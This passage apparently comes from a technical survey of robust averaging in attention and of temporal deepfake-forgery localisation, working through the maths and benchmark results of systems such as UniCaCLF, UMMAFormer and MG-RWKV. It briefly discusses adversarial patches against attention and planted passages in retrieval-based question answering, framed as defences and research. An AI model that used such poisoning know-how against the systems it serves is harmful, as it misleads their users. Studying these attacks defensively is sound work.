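In later designs that use deformable attention, each query samples only a few keys, so no single token can capture all the queries, as *Corrupting Attention* (2026) explains. Attackers responded by using two patches, where the first redirects the sampling of nearby tokens to the second. *Corrupting Attention* introduces an attack on attention that uses a bounded perturbation people hardly notice instead of a patch.

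### Errors that fade and errors that renew themselves

Many running averages fade old content in the same way as Event-VStream's merging rule. They update the global context g with each new feature x:

$$g \leftarrow \beta g+(1-\beta)x, \qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

After one bad update to the combined representation, each later update multiplies the error by β, so a fraction β^k of it remains after k updates. At β = 0.9, about 12 per cent remains after 20 updates.

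Suppose a model uses this rule to follow the man in the storeroom from frame 31. The five manipulated frames make up 41 per cent of the average at frame 52 and 6 per cent at frame 70, compared with 23 and 12.5 per cent in the equal-weight average of the Global Context Module. Fading gives a manipulated segment more influence at first and less later, which helps an attacker who acts just before the operator asks a question. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Mamba, a network that updates a fixed-size state instead of using attention. Without training against outliers, Mamba is more vulnerable than softmax attention to outliers that come close to the question.

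The 12 per cent figure assumes that later features do not depend on the corrupted context. They do in memories that store the model's own outputs, such as the Global Context Module, where each predicted mask feeds into the next update. As a simple model of this loop, let a fraction γ of the context's error reappear in every new feature. Each step then multiplies the error by β + (1 − β)γ instead of β. At β = 0.9 the results are:

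| γ, the share of the error that each new feature repeats | Error left after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 149% |

At γ = 1 the error never fades, and above 1 it grows, even if every later frame is genuine. In a real model γ changes from frame to frame. It may drop when the object is easy to recognise and rise when two similar objects stand close together. Changing β would affect the speed of recovery, but the model still would not recover where γ stays at 1 or above.

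### Breakdown points

Designers can also replace the average with an estimate that is less sensitive to extreme values. Researchers usually compare such estimates by their breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) traces the concept to work by Donoho and Huber in 1982.

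Suppose a feature equals 1 in every genuine frame of a 100-frame clip, and an attacker sets it to 100 in some frames. The 5 per cent trimmed mean discards the five highest and five lowest values before averaging, and the median takes the middle of the sorted values.

| Estimate | 5 manipulated frames | 6 manipulated frames | 51 manipulated frames | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.95 | 6.94 | 51.5 | 0% |
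| 5% trimmed mean | 1 | 2.1 | 51.6 | 5% |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 100 | 50% |

The mean has a breakdown point of zero because one sufficiently extreme value can move it any distance, however many values there are. Normalised features are bounded, so their mean may still be adequate against a short segment. The median and trimmed mean are less precise than the mean on clean data. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which compares the three for averaging the results of many models, the median needs about 57 per cent more data than the mean for the same precision, and the trimmed mean needs less than 1 per cent more.

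Attention can make a median less robust because it gives some frames more weight than others. A weighted median sorts the values and stops where the accumulated weight reaches one half. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) uses the known result that this median stays bounded as long as the corrupted items hold less than half the total weight. At s = 3, five manipulated frames out of 100 hold 51 per cent of the weight, so they can break a weighted median, whereas a median with equal weights would withstand 49 manipulated frames.

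Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, tested the median in simulated robots. At each query the robot's controller plans several steps ahead, so seven or eight overlapping predictions cover most moments, and the usual system combines them with a weighted mean. Jiang took the median of each coordinate instead. Over 53,704 time steps in which attacks had corrupted some but fewer than half of the predictions, the median never left the range of the clean predictions, while the mean left it in 81 to 93 per cent of steps. When exactly half the predictions were corrupt, the median left the range in 71 to 84 per cent of steps. In the largest comparison, where the attack hit three of every seven queries, the robot put a can in a bin in 67.5 per cent of attempts with the median and 33.5 per cent with the mean.

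Keeping an output within the clean range does not guarantee a correct result. Jiang also simulated an attacker who could choose any output within that range. When the attacker pushed the output as far as possible at each moment, the success rate on a harder task, fitting a nut onto a peg, was 83.5 per cent. When the attacker pushed in a consistent direction, it fell to 65 per cent. Such errors could also build up in a video model with a running memory.

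The median does not help when an attack shifts all the inputs by the same amount. A patch that remained in the robot's view affected every prediction almost identically, and the success rate was 19 per cent with both the mean and the median. In video, a universal perturbation on all 100 frames could have this effect. Jiang's proof covers every estimate that shifts with its inputs, so a different kind of average would not solve the problem.

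### Robust replacements for softmax attention

Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, applied this kind of statistics inside attention. They start from the fact that, with normalised keys, softmax attention is a form of kernel regression. It averages the values v_j with weights k_σ(q − k_j), where k_σ is a Gaussian function that shrinks as the key gets further from the query. Their first method adds weights ω that shrink for untypical tokens:

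$$\hat h=\frac{\sum_j v_j\,\omega_j^{\text{joint}}\,k_\sigma(q-k_j)}{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{marginal}}\,k_\sigma(q-k_j)}.$$

The weights in the numerator depend on how unusual a token's key and value are together, while the weights in the denominator depend only on its key. One variant calculates the weights in a single step from an initial estimate, and a slower variant finds them by solving an optimisation problem.

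The second method, median-of-means attention, draws B random subsets of the tokens. For each subset it calculates how closely the keys match the query on average, and it selects the subset I whose average is the median. It then applies attention to that subset alone:

$$\hat h=\frac{\sum_{j\in I}v_j\,k_\sigma(q-k_j)}{\sum_{j\in I}k_\sigma(q-k_j)}.$$

On ImageNet, with perturbations of 1/255, the best re-weighting method raised a small transformer's accuracy under PGD attack from 41.8 to 44.5 per cent, and median-of-means attention raised it to 43.8. Median-of-means attention produced a larger gain on text in which an attack had replaced keywords with "AAA", reducing perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 74.6 to 52.1.

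This method does not keep the median's breakdown point in the form Han and colleagues ran on text. They drew tokens with replacement to make subsets 80 per cent as long as the original sequence. If 5 of 100 tokens are manipulated, fewer than 2 per cent of such subsets would contain none of them, so the median subset almost certainly contains some. The method also selects the subset by its keys, so a forged value with an ordinary key can still be included. Voting over separate groups of frames, covered in a later section, avoids this overlap between subsets.

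Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, modify the last step of attention, where the model adds up the values. The ordinary output z = Σ a_j v_j is the point that minimises Σ a_j‖v_j − z‖². Squaring makes distant values count heavily, so Hou and colleagues use a penalty that stops growing beyond a cutoff γ (a different quantity from the γ above). The output then comes from repeating, usually three times, the update

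$$z\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}, \qquad w_j=\max\!\left(\frac{1}{\lVert v_j-z\rVert}-\frac{1}{\gamma},\,0\right).$$

A value further than γ from the current estimate gets a weight of zero. However, the attention weights a_j remain in the formula, and they can cause the defence to discard the genuine frames instead of the manipulated ones. Suppose 95 genuine frames have the value 0, five manipulated frames have the value 10, γ is at its default of 4, and the update starts from the ordinary attention output. At s = 2 that output is 2.8. The manipulated frames are 7.2 away, so the update discards them and returns the correct value, 0. At s = 5 the output is 8.9, which puts the genuine frames beyond the cutoff, so the update discards them and returns 10.

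The reported gains for images are much larger than those of Han and colleagues. On the small images of CIFAR-10, a transformer's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.26 to 33.4 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.7 to 98.4 per cent. But a token whose weight is exactly zero passes no gradient back through its value, so PGD can miss attacks that would work. An attack designed to raise the weights a_j, as Lovisotto and colleagues did, would be a more demanding test than PGD on the classification error alone.

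More recent papers apply the robust step at different points. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) estimates each token's reliability separately for each query, since a token may be reliable for one query and unreliable for another. Its weights decline more slowly with distance than softmax weights, which are a limiting case of the method. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (2026) takes the median of the scores across attention heads, so that one head with extreme scores cannot distort the result. This could help if a patch distorts the scores of only a few heads, but not if it distorts most of them.

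*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) instead uses high attention as a warning sign. It reports that, in systems that answer questions from retrieved texts, successful planted passages contained a few tokens with disproportionately high attention. The defence adds up the attention on each passage's most-attended tokens and compares the totals. A video model could compare segments in the same way, although an important genuine segment would also stand out.

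### Rare genuine events

A brief genuine event is also an outlier, so all these methods can suppress it. In the earlier example, the unedited footage shows the man only from frame 48 to frame 52. If each frame's value is 1 when he is visible and 0 when he is not, the mean is 0.05, but the 5 per cent trimmed mean and the median are both 0. A model that relies on the trimmed mean or the median would therefore miss him.

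The same problem appears in the weight formula. If the operator asks whether anyone was at the door, a good model should give the five frames with the man a high score. With s = 5 they get 89 per cent of the weight, which is correct here but would be a successful attack if the frames were forged. Limiting s to 2 would reduce their share to 28 per cent, whether they were forged or genuine. Caps on each segment's share of a streaming model's memory, discussed in a later section, involve the same trade-off.

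Better averaging cannot completely remove this conflict. Two clips might share 95 identical frames of an empty doorway and show a man in the other five. He was really there in the first clip, but an attacker inserted him in the second. If the forgery is good enough to produce the same features, the model receives the same input from both clips and must give the same answer. To tell them apart, it needs other evidence, such as traces left by a video generator or footage from a second camera.

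It is less clear how often the conflict arises in practice. Govindarajan and colleagues built a small task in which one vector in a sequence held the answer and differed statistically from the rest. In half of the training examples, a misleading shortcut also pointed to that vector. Models that normalised both queries and keys almost never learned the correct rule, while those that normalised only the keys learned it in 58 per cent of runs. The researchers attribute the failures to the loss of the vectors' lengths, which had marked the answer as unusual. This cannot fully explain the difference, because normalising only the keys also discards the keys' lengths. It probably also matters that models that normalise only the keys can still sharpen attention for a single query.

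Han and colleagues found that median-of-means attention filtered out infrequent words especially well. On clean text it raised perplexity from 34.3 to 34.7, and on a set of spoken digits it lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 97.6 per cent. Jiang found no significant loss on clean data. However, average accuracy may hide the harm from this filtering, because most test examples do not depend on a few unusual tokens. A fair test for video would compare errors on clips whose correct answer depends on one genuine second with errors caused by one forged second.

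A model can also keep the unusual frames and report them. It could use a median or trimmed mean as a reference for the clip's normal appearance, measure how far each moment lies from it, and show a person the most distant ones. The operator would then see the man at frame 48, and the examiner would have a candidate forgery to inspect. UniCaCLF, a system for locating forged segments, also compares moments with a global context, which its context updater revises.

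## Finding forged segments by comparing each moment with the whole video

Temporal forgery localisation gives a forensic examiner the start and end times of a forged segment. According to *DeformTrace* (2026), most research still classifies whole videos, and progress on localisation has begun only with recent datasets. Several leading methods compare each moment with the rest of the video, but the rest may contain forged moments too.

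### Locating a segment and scoring the result

Most systems adapt networks from temporal action localisation, which finds when an action such as a long jump starts and ends. A pretrained network turns the video into a sequence of feature vectors, one for each short stretch, or moment. Further layers refine this sequence at several time scales, forming a feature pyramid. At each position, one small network estimates how likely the moment is to be forged, and another estimates how far it is from the start and end of the forged segment.

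The pretrained network has often learned to recognise actions from what the scene shows rather than from traces of editing. *ActivityForensics* (2026) warns that models taken directly from action localisation often overfit to a scene's content. Most methods also need training videos with a label for every frame. *GEM-TFL* (2026) is designed to learn from just one label per video, genuine or fake.

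The usual measure of a predicted segment's accuracy is temporal intersection over union (tIoU), the time the predicted and true segments share divided by the total time they cover. In the storeroom clip, the true segment is frames 48 to 52. A prediction of frames 48 to 53 has a tIoU of 5/6, or 0.83, and one of frames 49 to 53 has 4/6, or 0.67. Small errors therefore lower tIoU most for short segments, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *UMMAFormer*. They say that shifting a half-second segment by 0.1 seconds lowers tIoU by 20 per cent, but the formula gives 0.4/0.6, a loss of a third.

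Evaluators count a prediction as correct if its tIoU reaches a threshold. They then rank all predictions by confidence and score the ranking's precision from 0 to 100, which gives the average precision (AP). At a threshold of 0.5 (AP@0.5), rough matches count as correct. At 0.95 (AP@0.95), the total error on a one-second segment can be only about 0.05 seconds, or a quarter of a frame in the storeroom clip. Average recall (AR) is the share of true segments that a system finds within a fixed number of predictions per video, such as 10 or 100, averaged over several thresholds. AR does not penalise false alarms, so AP is usually more relevant to an examiner.

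Finding one forged frame is easier than finding the whole segment. In a test in *MARS* (2026), 64-frame clips contained 16 or 32 forged frames. The highest-scoring frame was forged in 93.3 per cent of clips, compared with 37.5 per cent by chance, but ranking the entire segment above the genuine frames was harder. Where people are speaking, a system can avoid estimating the segment's boundaries by classifying each spoken word as genuine or forged, as *Word-Anchored Temporal Forgery Localization* (2026) does.

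### The assumption and its circularity

*Context-aware TFL* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents UniCaCLF, a system that relies on the assumption that the features of forged moments lie further from the global context than those of genuine moments. The system starts with the plain average of all moments as its global context, so forged moments affect the reference they are compared with.

A simple case shows when this works. Suppose that every genuine moment has the feature a, every forged moment has the feature b, and a share p of the moments is forged. The average is then

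$$g=(1-p)\,a+p\,b,$$

which lies at a distance of p‖b − a‖ from the genuine moments and (1 − p)‖b − a‖ from the forged ones. If 10 per cent of the moments are forged, they lie nine times as far from the average as the genuine moments do. At 50 per cent the two distances are equal, and above that the genuine moments look like the anomaly. A median would not solve this, since its breakdown point is also 50 per cent.

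The assumption can also fail when the forged segment is short. In the storeroom clip, the man is in view for 40 of the 100 frames, and the other 60 show an empty doorway. If an attacker hides him in frames 48 to 52 by copying five of the empty frames, the forged frames look like the majority, while the remaining 35 genuine frames with the man lie further from the average. If the two kinds of frame have features of equal length at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity to the average is 0.88 for the forged frames and 0.47 for the genuine frames with the man. The copied frames also contain no generator traces, so a detector would have to rely on the jumps at frames 48 and 53 or on finding the duplicate frames.

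### How UniCaCLF strengthens unusual moments

UniCaCLF passes the moments through six layers, each of which has two steps. The first strengthens moments that differ from the global context. With x_t for the feature of moment t, g for the global context and l for the layer, the activation step is

$$x_t^{(l)}=x_t^{(l-1)}+\max\{0,\,-\cos(\phi_q(g^{(l-1)}),\,\phi_k(x_t^{(l-1)}))\}\;\phi_v(x_t^{(l-1)}).$$

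The functions φ_q, φ_k and φ_v are learned and play the same roles as the query, key and value in attention. If the cosine similarity between the transformed context and a transformed moment is −0.6, the layer adds 0.6 times φ_v(x_t) to that moment. If the similarity is 0.1, the moment stays unchanged, because the step acts only on negative similarities. The learned transformations must therefore give forged moments a negative similarity to the context, not just a lower similarity than other moments have.

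Comparing each moment with the whole video amplifies outliers, whereas the robust averages in the previous section suppress them. A brief genuine event therefore stands out too, unless the system has been trained to distinguish it from a forgery.

### What the context updater removes

The second step, the adaptive context updater, tries to keep forged moments out of the reference. It computes each moment's cosine similarity to the previous context, converts the similarities to weights with a softmax, and blends the weighted average with the previous context:

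$$s_t=\cos(x_t^{(l)},g^{(l-1)}),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

$$g^{(l)}=\beta\,g^{(l-1)}+(1-\beta)\sum_t\alpha_t\,x_t^{(l)}.$$

The system learns the value of β during training. Suppose that 10 of 100 moments are forged, with a similarity of 0.1 to the context, and that the genuine ones have a similarity of 0.9. The combined weight of the forged moments is

$$\frac{10\,e^{0.1}}{10\,e^{0.1}+90\,e^{0.9}}=\frac{11.1}{11.1+221.4}\approx 4.8\%.$$

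The updater has roughly halved the contamination. If β is 0.5, the first new context is still 7.4 per cent forged content, because half of it comes from the old average. Later updates bring the figure closer to 4.8 per cent, but it can't fall below that while the similarities stay the same, because every layer averages over all the moments again.

The softmax limits how much the updater can remove. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, and the formula does not divide them by a small constant (a "temperature") to sharpen the differences, so one moment can have at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. Even if the forged moments had a similarity of −1 to the context and the genuine ones had a similarity of 1, the forged tenth would keep 1.5 per cent of the weight. A temperature of 0.1 would cut the 4.8 per cent in the example to about 0.004 per cent, but it would also do more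 damage whenever the context favoured the forged moments.

The two steps can also work against each other. The printed equations don't scale the moment vectors to equal length before the updater adds them. If the activation step made each forged vector 1.5 times as long without changing its direction, its similarity would stay at 0.1, but the forged share of the sum would rise from 4.8 to about 7 per cent. The learned function φ_v may prevent this in practice by also changing the vector's direction.

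When most moments are forged, the updater increases the contamination. The table shows the result of one weighting step, assuming that genuine and forged features have equal length and are at right angles to each other, and that the context starts as their unweighted average.

| Share of forged moments | Similarity of forged moments to context | Similarity of genuine moments to context | Weight of forged moments after the step |
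|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.99 | 4% |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.92 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.92 | 0.39 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 96% |

UniCaCLF might still find forged segments that make up most of a video, because its final classifier learns from labelled examples and could detect traces of editing directly. Its benchmarks are a poor test of this, since the forged segments in Lav-DF last at most 1.6 seconds and almost all those in TVIL last less than one second.

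### Contrast within one video

The labels also enter through a contrastive loss, a training penalty that pulls some features together and pushes others apart. For each video it takes the global context g, the J genuine moments x⁺ and the K forged moments x⁻, and computes

$$L=-\log\frac{\frac1J\sum_j e^{g\cdot x_j^+/\tau}}{\frac1J\sum_j e^{g\cdot x_j^+/\tau}+\sum_k e^{g\cdot x_k^-/\tau}}.$$

The constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. For example, if τ = 1 and 90 genuine moments have g·x = 0.9 while 10 forged ones have g·x = 0.1, the loss is 1.70. If training moves the forged moments to −0.9, the loss falls to 0.98, and those moments then have the negative similarities that the activation step requires.

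Yin and colleagues compute the loss separately for each video because different editing tools leave different traces. A moment from one video could look forged next to another video merely because the two differ in content or quality. But the labels are available only during training, so with a new video the system has to start from the contaminated average.

### What the updater added in tests

Yin and colleagues compared UniCaCLF with forgery detectors and with two action localisers, ActionFormer and *TriDet* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). ActionFormer uses self-attention, which relates the moments of a sequence to one another. *TriDet* replaces self-attention with convolutions, which are weighted sums over neighbouring moments.

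| Test data | Altered content | AP@0.5 | AP@0.95 | Best competitor at AP@0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lav-DF | Faces and speech | 97.8 | 53.6 | UMMAFormer, 37.2 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | Faces and speech | 99.0 | 52.7 | UMMAFormer, 41.2 |
| TVIL | Erased objects | 87.1 | 75.0 | ActionFormer, 70.9 |
| HAD | A few words of speech | 99.9 | 91.5 | TriDet, 85.5 |
| Psynd, after training on HAD | Synthetic speech | 44.1 | 3.7 | ActionFormer, 1.5 |

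UniCaCLF's advantage is mainly in locating exact boundaries. At AP@0.5, it scored slightly below UMMAFormer on Lav-DF and 2.3 points below it on TVIL. Yin and colleagues suggest that leaving out self-attention reduced UniCaCLF's ability to relate moments over time.

They tested the individual parts on TVIL, starting from a version with ordinary convolutions instead of the two steps and no contrastive loss. The average in the table is over AP@0.5, AP@0.75 and AP@0.95.

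| Parts in use | Average AP | AP@0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutions only | 72.31 | 61.56 |
| Activation step | 79.83 | 69.11 |
| Activation step and updater | 79.95 | 71.73 |
| Activation step and contrastive loss | 80.41 | 73.09 |
| All three | 82.27 | 74.99 |

The activation step accounts for most of the gain. Without the contrastive loss, the updater raised the average by only 0.12 points and lowered AP@0.5 from 86.82 to 85.43. With the loss, the updater raised the average by 1.86 points. TVIL's test set contains 463 forged segments, so each accounts for about 0.2 points of recall, and a difference of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. The larger gain may be real, but changing the number of layers moved the average even more, from 79.60 with two layers to 82.48 with seven.

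The single-layer version updates its context too late for any activation step to use, so at test time it compares moments only with the plain average. It still scored 81.74, about half a point below the six-layer system. This suggests that cleaning the context at test time added little on TVIL, which is plausible for short forgeries because they barely shift the average. However, the updater could still have helped during training through the contrastive loss, and the two versions also differ in their time scales. A better test would gradually increase the forged share of the video, with and without the updater.

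### Does self-attention make moments too alike?

Yin and colleagues left out self-attention partly because of an argument by Shi, Zhong and colleagues about an effect they call rank loss. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so every output is an average of the values. Averaging makes features more similar, and a boundary is harder to locate when the moments on either side look alike.

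For example, two moments with the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart. If each is replaced by a weighted average, with a weight of 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on the other, the results are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which are 44 degrees apart. A second step with the same weights reduces the angle to 18 degrees. In *Temporal Action Localization with Enhanced Instant Discriminability*, Shi, Cao and colleagues (2023) prove that such averaging can't increase the largest angle between any two features in a set, provided the averages never equal zero. They also cite Dong and colleagues (2021), who found that all tokens rapidly converge on one direction in a newly initialised network made only of attention layers. Real transformers also have other layers that can pull the features apart again, but according to Shi and colleagues, these only partly slow the convergence.

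To measure the effect in trained models, they computed the average cosine similarity between each moment and the mean of its video. On HACS, a dataset of human actions, self-attention raised this similarity above its level in the original features, and their convolutional layer kept it lower. Replacing self-attention with that layer also raised the average action localisation score on another benchmark, THUMOS14, from 66.8 to 68.3.

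These results do not establish that averaging limited accuracy. Shi and colleagues replaced self-attention with an ordinary convolution that covered the same number of moments. A convolution is not restricted to averaging, because its weights need not be positive or add up to 1, yet the score on THUMOS14 fell from 66.8 to 64.9. They attribute the drop to the limited power of a single convolution. Their own layer's better result may therefore have come from its other features, such as its combination of several time scales.

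Average similarity is also a doubtful measure for forgery detection, because what matters is the gap between genuine and forged moments. Suppose 95 genuine moments have a similarity of 1 to the mean and five forged ones have a similarity of 0. The average of 0.95 suggests a severe loss of contrast, yet the two groups are easy to separate. If all 100 moments had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be lower, but the groups would be indistinguishable by similarity.

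On TVIL, Yin and colleagues found that UniCaCLF's layers produced a lower average similarity than self-attention or the convolutional layer. But UniCaCLF's similarity rose steeply with depth, and beyond four layers it was higher than the convolutional layer's. Their accuracy results don't fit the argument well either. Self-attention may blur boundaries, but removing it does not reliably help a forgery detector. ActionFormer, which uses self-attention, beat TriDet, which does not, at AP@0.95 by 33.6 to 23.6 on Lav-DF, by 36.8 to 10.3 on AV-Deepfake1M and by 70.9 to 62.7 on TVIL, though TriDet won on the audio dataset HAD. Yin and colleagues attribute TriDet's weakness to its use of information about the scene's content, which hardly changes when someone forges a short segment.

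### Learning normality from other videos

UMMAFormer reduces the circularity by learning what is normal from unmodified videos. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to reproduce the features of these videos as exactly as possible. Its reconstruction should then be less accurate in forged segments.

Zhang and colleagues found the size of the error too unreliable to use directly. Some genuine footage is hard to reconstruct, and some forged footage resembles genuine footage closely enough to pass. They therefore use the reconstruction inside attention. With F for the original features and F̂ for the reconstructed ones, the output is

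$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(F)^\top K(\hat F)}{\sqrt C}\right)V(F).$$

The queries and values come from the video and the keys from its reconstruction, and C is the length of a feature vector. A moment that the autoencoder reproduces badly therefore gets a different pattern of attention weights, which the later layers can learn to recognise. The forged segment still affects its own reconstruction, because the autoencoder receives the whole video. But even if most of the video is forged, that doesn't change what the autoencoder has learned from thousands of others.

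The benefit of reconstruction depended on the type of forgery. Zhang and colleagues built TVIL from YouTube clips by erasing objects for random periods with four inpainting tools, which fill the gap with invented background. On TVIL, reconstruction raised the AP@0.95 of their ActionFormer baseline from 28.1 to 51.7. On Lav-DF, the score barely changed, from 40.38 to 40.53. Adding a new feature pyramid to the reconstruction raised the TVIL score to 62.4 but lowered the Lav-DF score to 37.6. Yin and colleagues argue that reconstruction is insensitive to very small anomalies.

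An unusual genuine scene can also be hard to reconstruct, so using other videos as the reference may cause false alarms when the camera or setting is new. *Mining Forgery Traces from Reconstruction Error* (2026) uses both other videos and the video itself as references. Its autoencoder learns only from authentic videos, while a contrastive loss within each video pulls authentic moments together and separates them from the most suspicious ones.

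### Comparing a moment with its neighbours and with similar frames

A single average can also be a poor reference for a video that legitimately changes scene. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *DDNet*, replace it with two sets of links between frames, which they call streams. The local stream connects frames i and j with a strength that depends only on the time between them:

$$A(i,j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|i-j|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

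If σ were two frames, the link from frame 48 to frame 47 would have a strength of 0.88, and the link to frame 38 would be practically zero. The long-range stream ignores time and connects frames whose learned features have a similarity above 0.7. A frame of the man at the door can draw on other frames of him from much earlier or later, and the empty doorway has little effect on the comparison. This also limits the influence of a forged segment, unless its frames are similar enough to genuine ones to pass the threshold, as the copied empty frames in the earlier example easily would.

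Zhao and colleagues argue that such links are necessary because transformers give too much attention to similar frames nearby and miss distant evidence. The evidence for this is indirect. On a balanced part of ForgeryNet, a large collection of forged faces, removing both the long-range and local streams lowered AP@0.95 from 57.4 to 51.1 and broke continuous forged segments into fragments. This result does not show how much the long-range links contributed on their own.

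Like UniCaCLF, DDNet outperformed UMMAFormer on TVIL only at the strictest of the three thresholds, AP@0.95, where it scored 70.8 to UMMAFormer's 62.4. At AP@0.5, it scored 81.6 to UMMAFormer's 88.7.

### A context that changes from moment to moment

Ni, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MG-RWKV*, keep a running state instead of one vector for the whole video. Their system builds on RWKV-7, a recurrent network whose computation grows in proportion to the video's length. At each moment it multiplies the old state by a decay factor and adds new content:

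$$s_t=e^{-e^{d_t}}\odot s_{t-1}+k_t\odot v_t+a_t\odot s_{t-1}.$$

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The values d_t and a_t depend on the current input, so the video's content determines how much of the past state the model keeps. Leaving a_t aside, d_t = −3 keeps 95 per cent of the state, while d_t = 1 keeps only 7 per cent. The model can therefore react to an abrupt change, but a forged moment with a high d_t could also erase most of the genuine context. A running average with a fixed decay would prevent this.

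One network processes the video forwards and another processes it backwards, so each moment has context from both sides. In each direction, the system works at three time scales and uses the two most suitable for each moment. Ni and colleagues also add a training penalty when neighbouring levels of the feature pyramid differ on authentic footage. The penalty excludes forged segments and a margin of eight frames around them, where different time scales may legitimately differ.

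Adding the backward pass raised AP@0.95 from 27.4 to 36.3 on Lav-DF and from 63.4 to 66.6 on TVIL. On TVIL the consistency penalty helped more, raising the score from 65.9 to 71.3. The complete system reached 38.5 on Lav-DF and 90.1 on Psynd, compared with 37.6 and 79.9 for UMMAFormer. Ni and colleagues call these results the best so far, but they did not compare against UniCaCLF, for which Yin and colleagues had reported higher AP@0.95 scores on Lav-DF and TVIL.

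### How far the published scores are comparable

All four forgery-detection systems have published scores on TVIL, but the baseline scores differ between papers. The table gives AP@0.95 as each paper reports it.

| System | UMMAFormer paper | UniCaCLF paper | DDNet paper | MG-RWKV paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | 28.2 | 70.9 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| TriDet | – | 62.7 | 0.4 | – |
| UMMAFormer | 62.4 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
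| The paper's own new system | 62.4 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 71.3 |

Part of the gap may come from the pretrained network that supplies the features. Zhang and colleagues used one trained on ActivityNet, and Yin and colleagues used the same type of network trained on Kinetics. Ni and colleagues list the same ActionFormer scores as Zhang and colleagues, so they probably copied them.

If 28.2 is a fair score for ActionFormer, each of the new designs is a large improvement on ordinary self-attention. If 70.9 is fair, an unmodified action localiser does as well as DDNet and MG-RWKV and better than UMMAFormer at this threshold, and UniCaCLF leads by only four points. The higher score seems more likely for a well-trained baseline, since a badly configured system can easily score too low, but only a comparison with identical features and equal tuning could show which score is fair.

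Scores also fall sharply when the training and test data come from different sources. DDNet's AP@0.5 on TVIL was 81.6 after training on TVIL, but 11.7 after training on ForgeryNet. UMMAFormer scored 3.0 in the same transfer test. When DDNet was trained on TVIL and tested on ForgeryNet, it scored 1.3. UniCaCLF computes a loss within each video, which should make it less dependent on a particular editing tool, and it did transfer to Psynd better than its competitors. But its AP@0.95 there was 3.7, while MG-RWKV scored 90.1 after training on Psynd. An examiner who doesn't know which tool the forger used should expect results closer to the transfer scores.

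## Tests of forgery detectors on short edits and adversarial noise

An examiner's footage can differ from a detector's training data in ways other than the editing tool used. The edit may cover a small part of the picture or a few seconds of the recording, a website may have compressed the file, and the forger may have added noise designed to fool the detector. Researchers have tested detectors under each of these conditions, but most of those detectors classify whole videos and do not locate forged segments.

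### Edits to part of a video

FakePartsBench, a test collection for the partial deepfakes known as FakeParts, holds more than 81,000 videos, about 44,000 of them partially edited. The edits include swapped faces, erased objects, pictures extended beyond their original borders and recoloured animals. For edits in time, a generator took the first and last frames of a source video and produced 21 frames between them. Nearly all the frames in such a sequence are generated, so even this category differs from a forged second inside a long recording.

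The creators ran seven existing detectors on the collection. Five judge each frame separately, and three of these (UnivFD, FatFormer and C2P-CLIP) build on CLIP, an attention-based model trained to match pictures with captions. The other two, DeMamba and AIGVDet, also use changes between frames. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that each detector assigned to a video being fake, and how often people judged it fake. It omits CNNDetection, which scored below 1 per cent in every category.

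| Footage | DeMamba | AIGVDet | NPR | UnivFD | FatFormer | C2P-CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 19.1 | 15.5 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 24.2 |
| Invented frames | 17.0 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 22.8 | 36.0 | 39.6 | 67.6 |
| Erased object | 8.9 | 7.4 | 26.4 | 33.7 | 21.3 | 17.1 | 58.8 |
| Extended picture | 7.2 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 80.0 |
| Swapped face | 26.5 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 62.0 | 100.0 | 61.2 |

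DeMamba and AIGVDet gave three kinds of edited video lower suspicion scores than genuine footage, so lowering their alarm threshold would not help. Across the whole collection, the two strongest CLIP-based detectors, C2P-CLIP and FatFormer, classified only 65.1 and 61.2 per cent of videos correctly. But their average precision, which measures how well they ranked fakes above genuine videos, was 98.7 and 96.7 per cent. Both could probably catch many more fakes with a lower threshold, provided the examiner had comparable footage to set it with.

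C2P-CLIP's perfect score on swapped faces may be partly due to the choice of footage. The swaps use clips from Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity videos, while the genuine examples include clips from YouTube-VOS, a general collection. A detector could partly separate the two by their source.

AIGVDet also shows how averaging can hide evidence. It gives equal weight to the scores of two networks, one that examines appearance and one that examines motion. On videos generated from a picture and a text prompt, the appearance network's average score was 86.2 per cent and the motion network's was 10.4. The combined score was 48.3, just under the usual threshold of 50.

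In the human study, each participant judged 20 clips, and about 75 per cent of the judgements were correct. The published account gives the number of participants as 80 in one place and 60 in another. People identified 70.0 per cent of partial fakes and 76.6 per cent of fully generated videos as fake, so partial edits were slightly harder to spot on average. None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted the edit to a detector.

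### Seconds inserted into genuine footage

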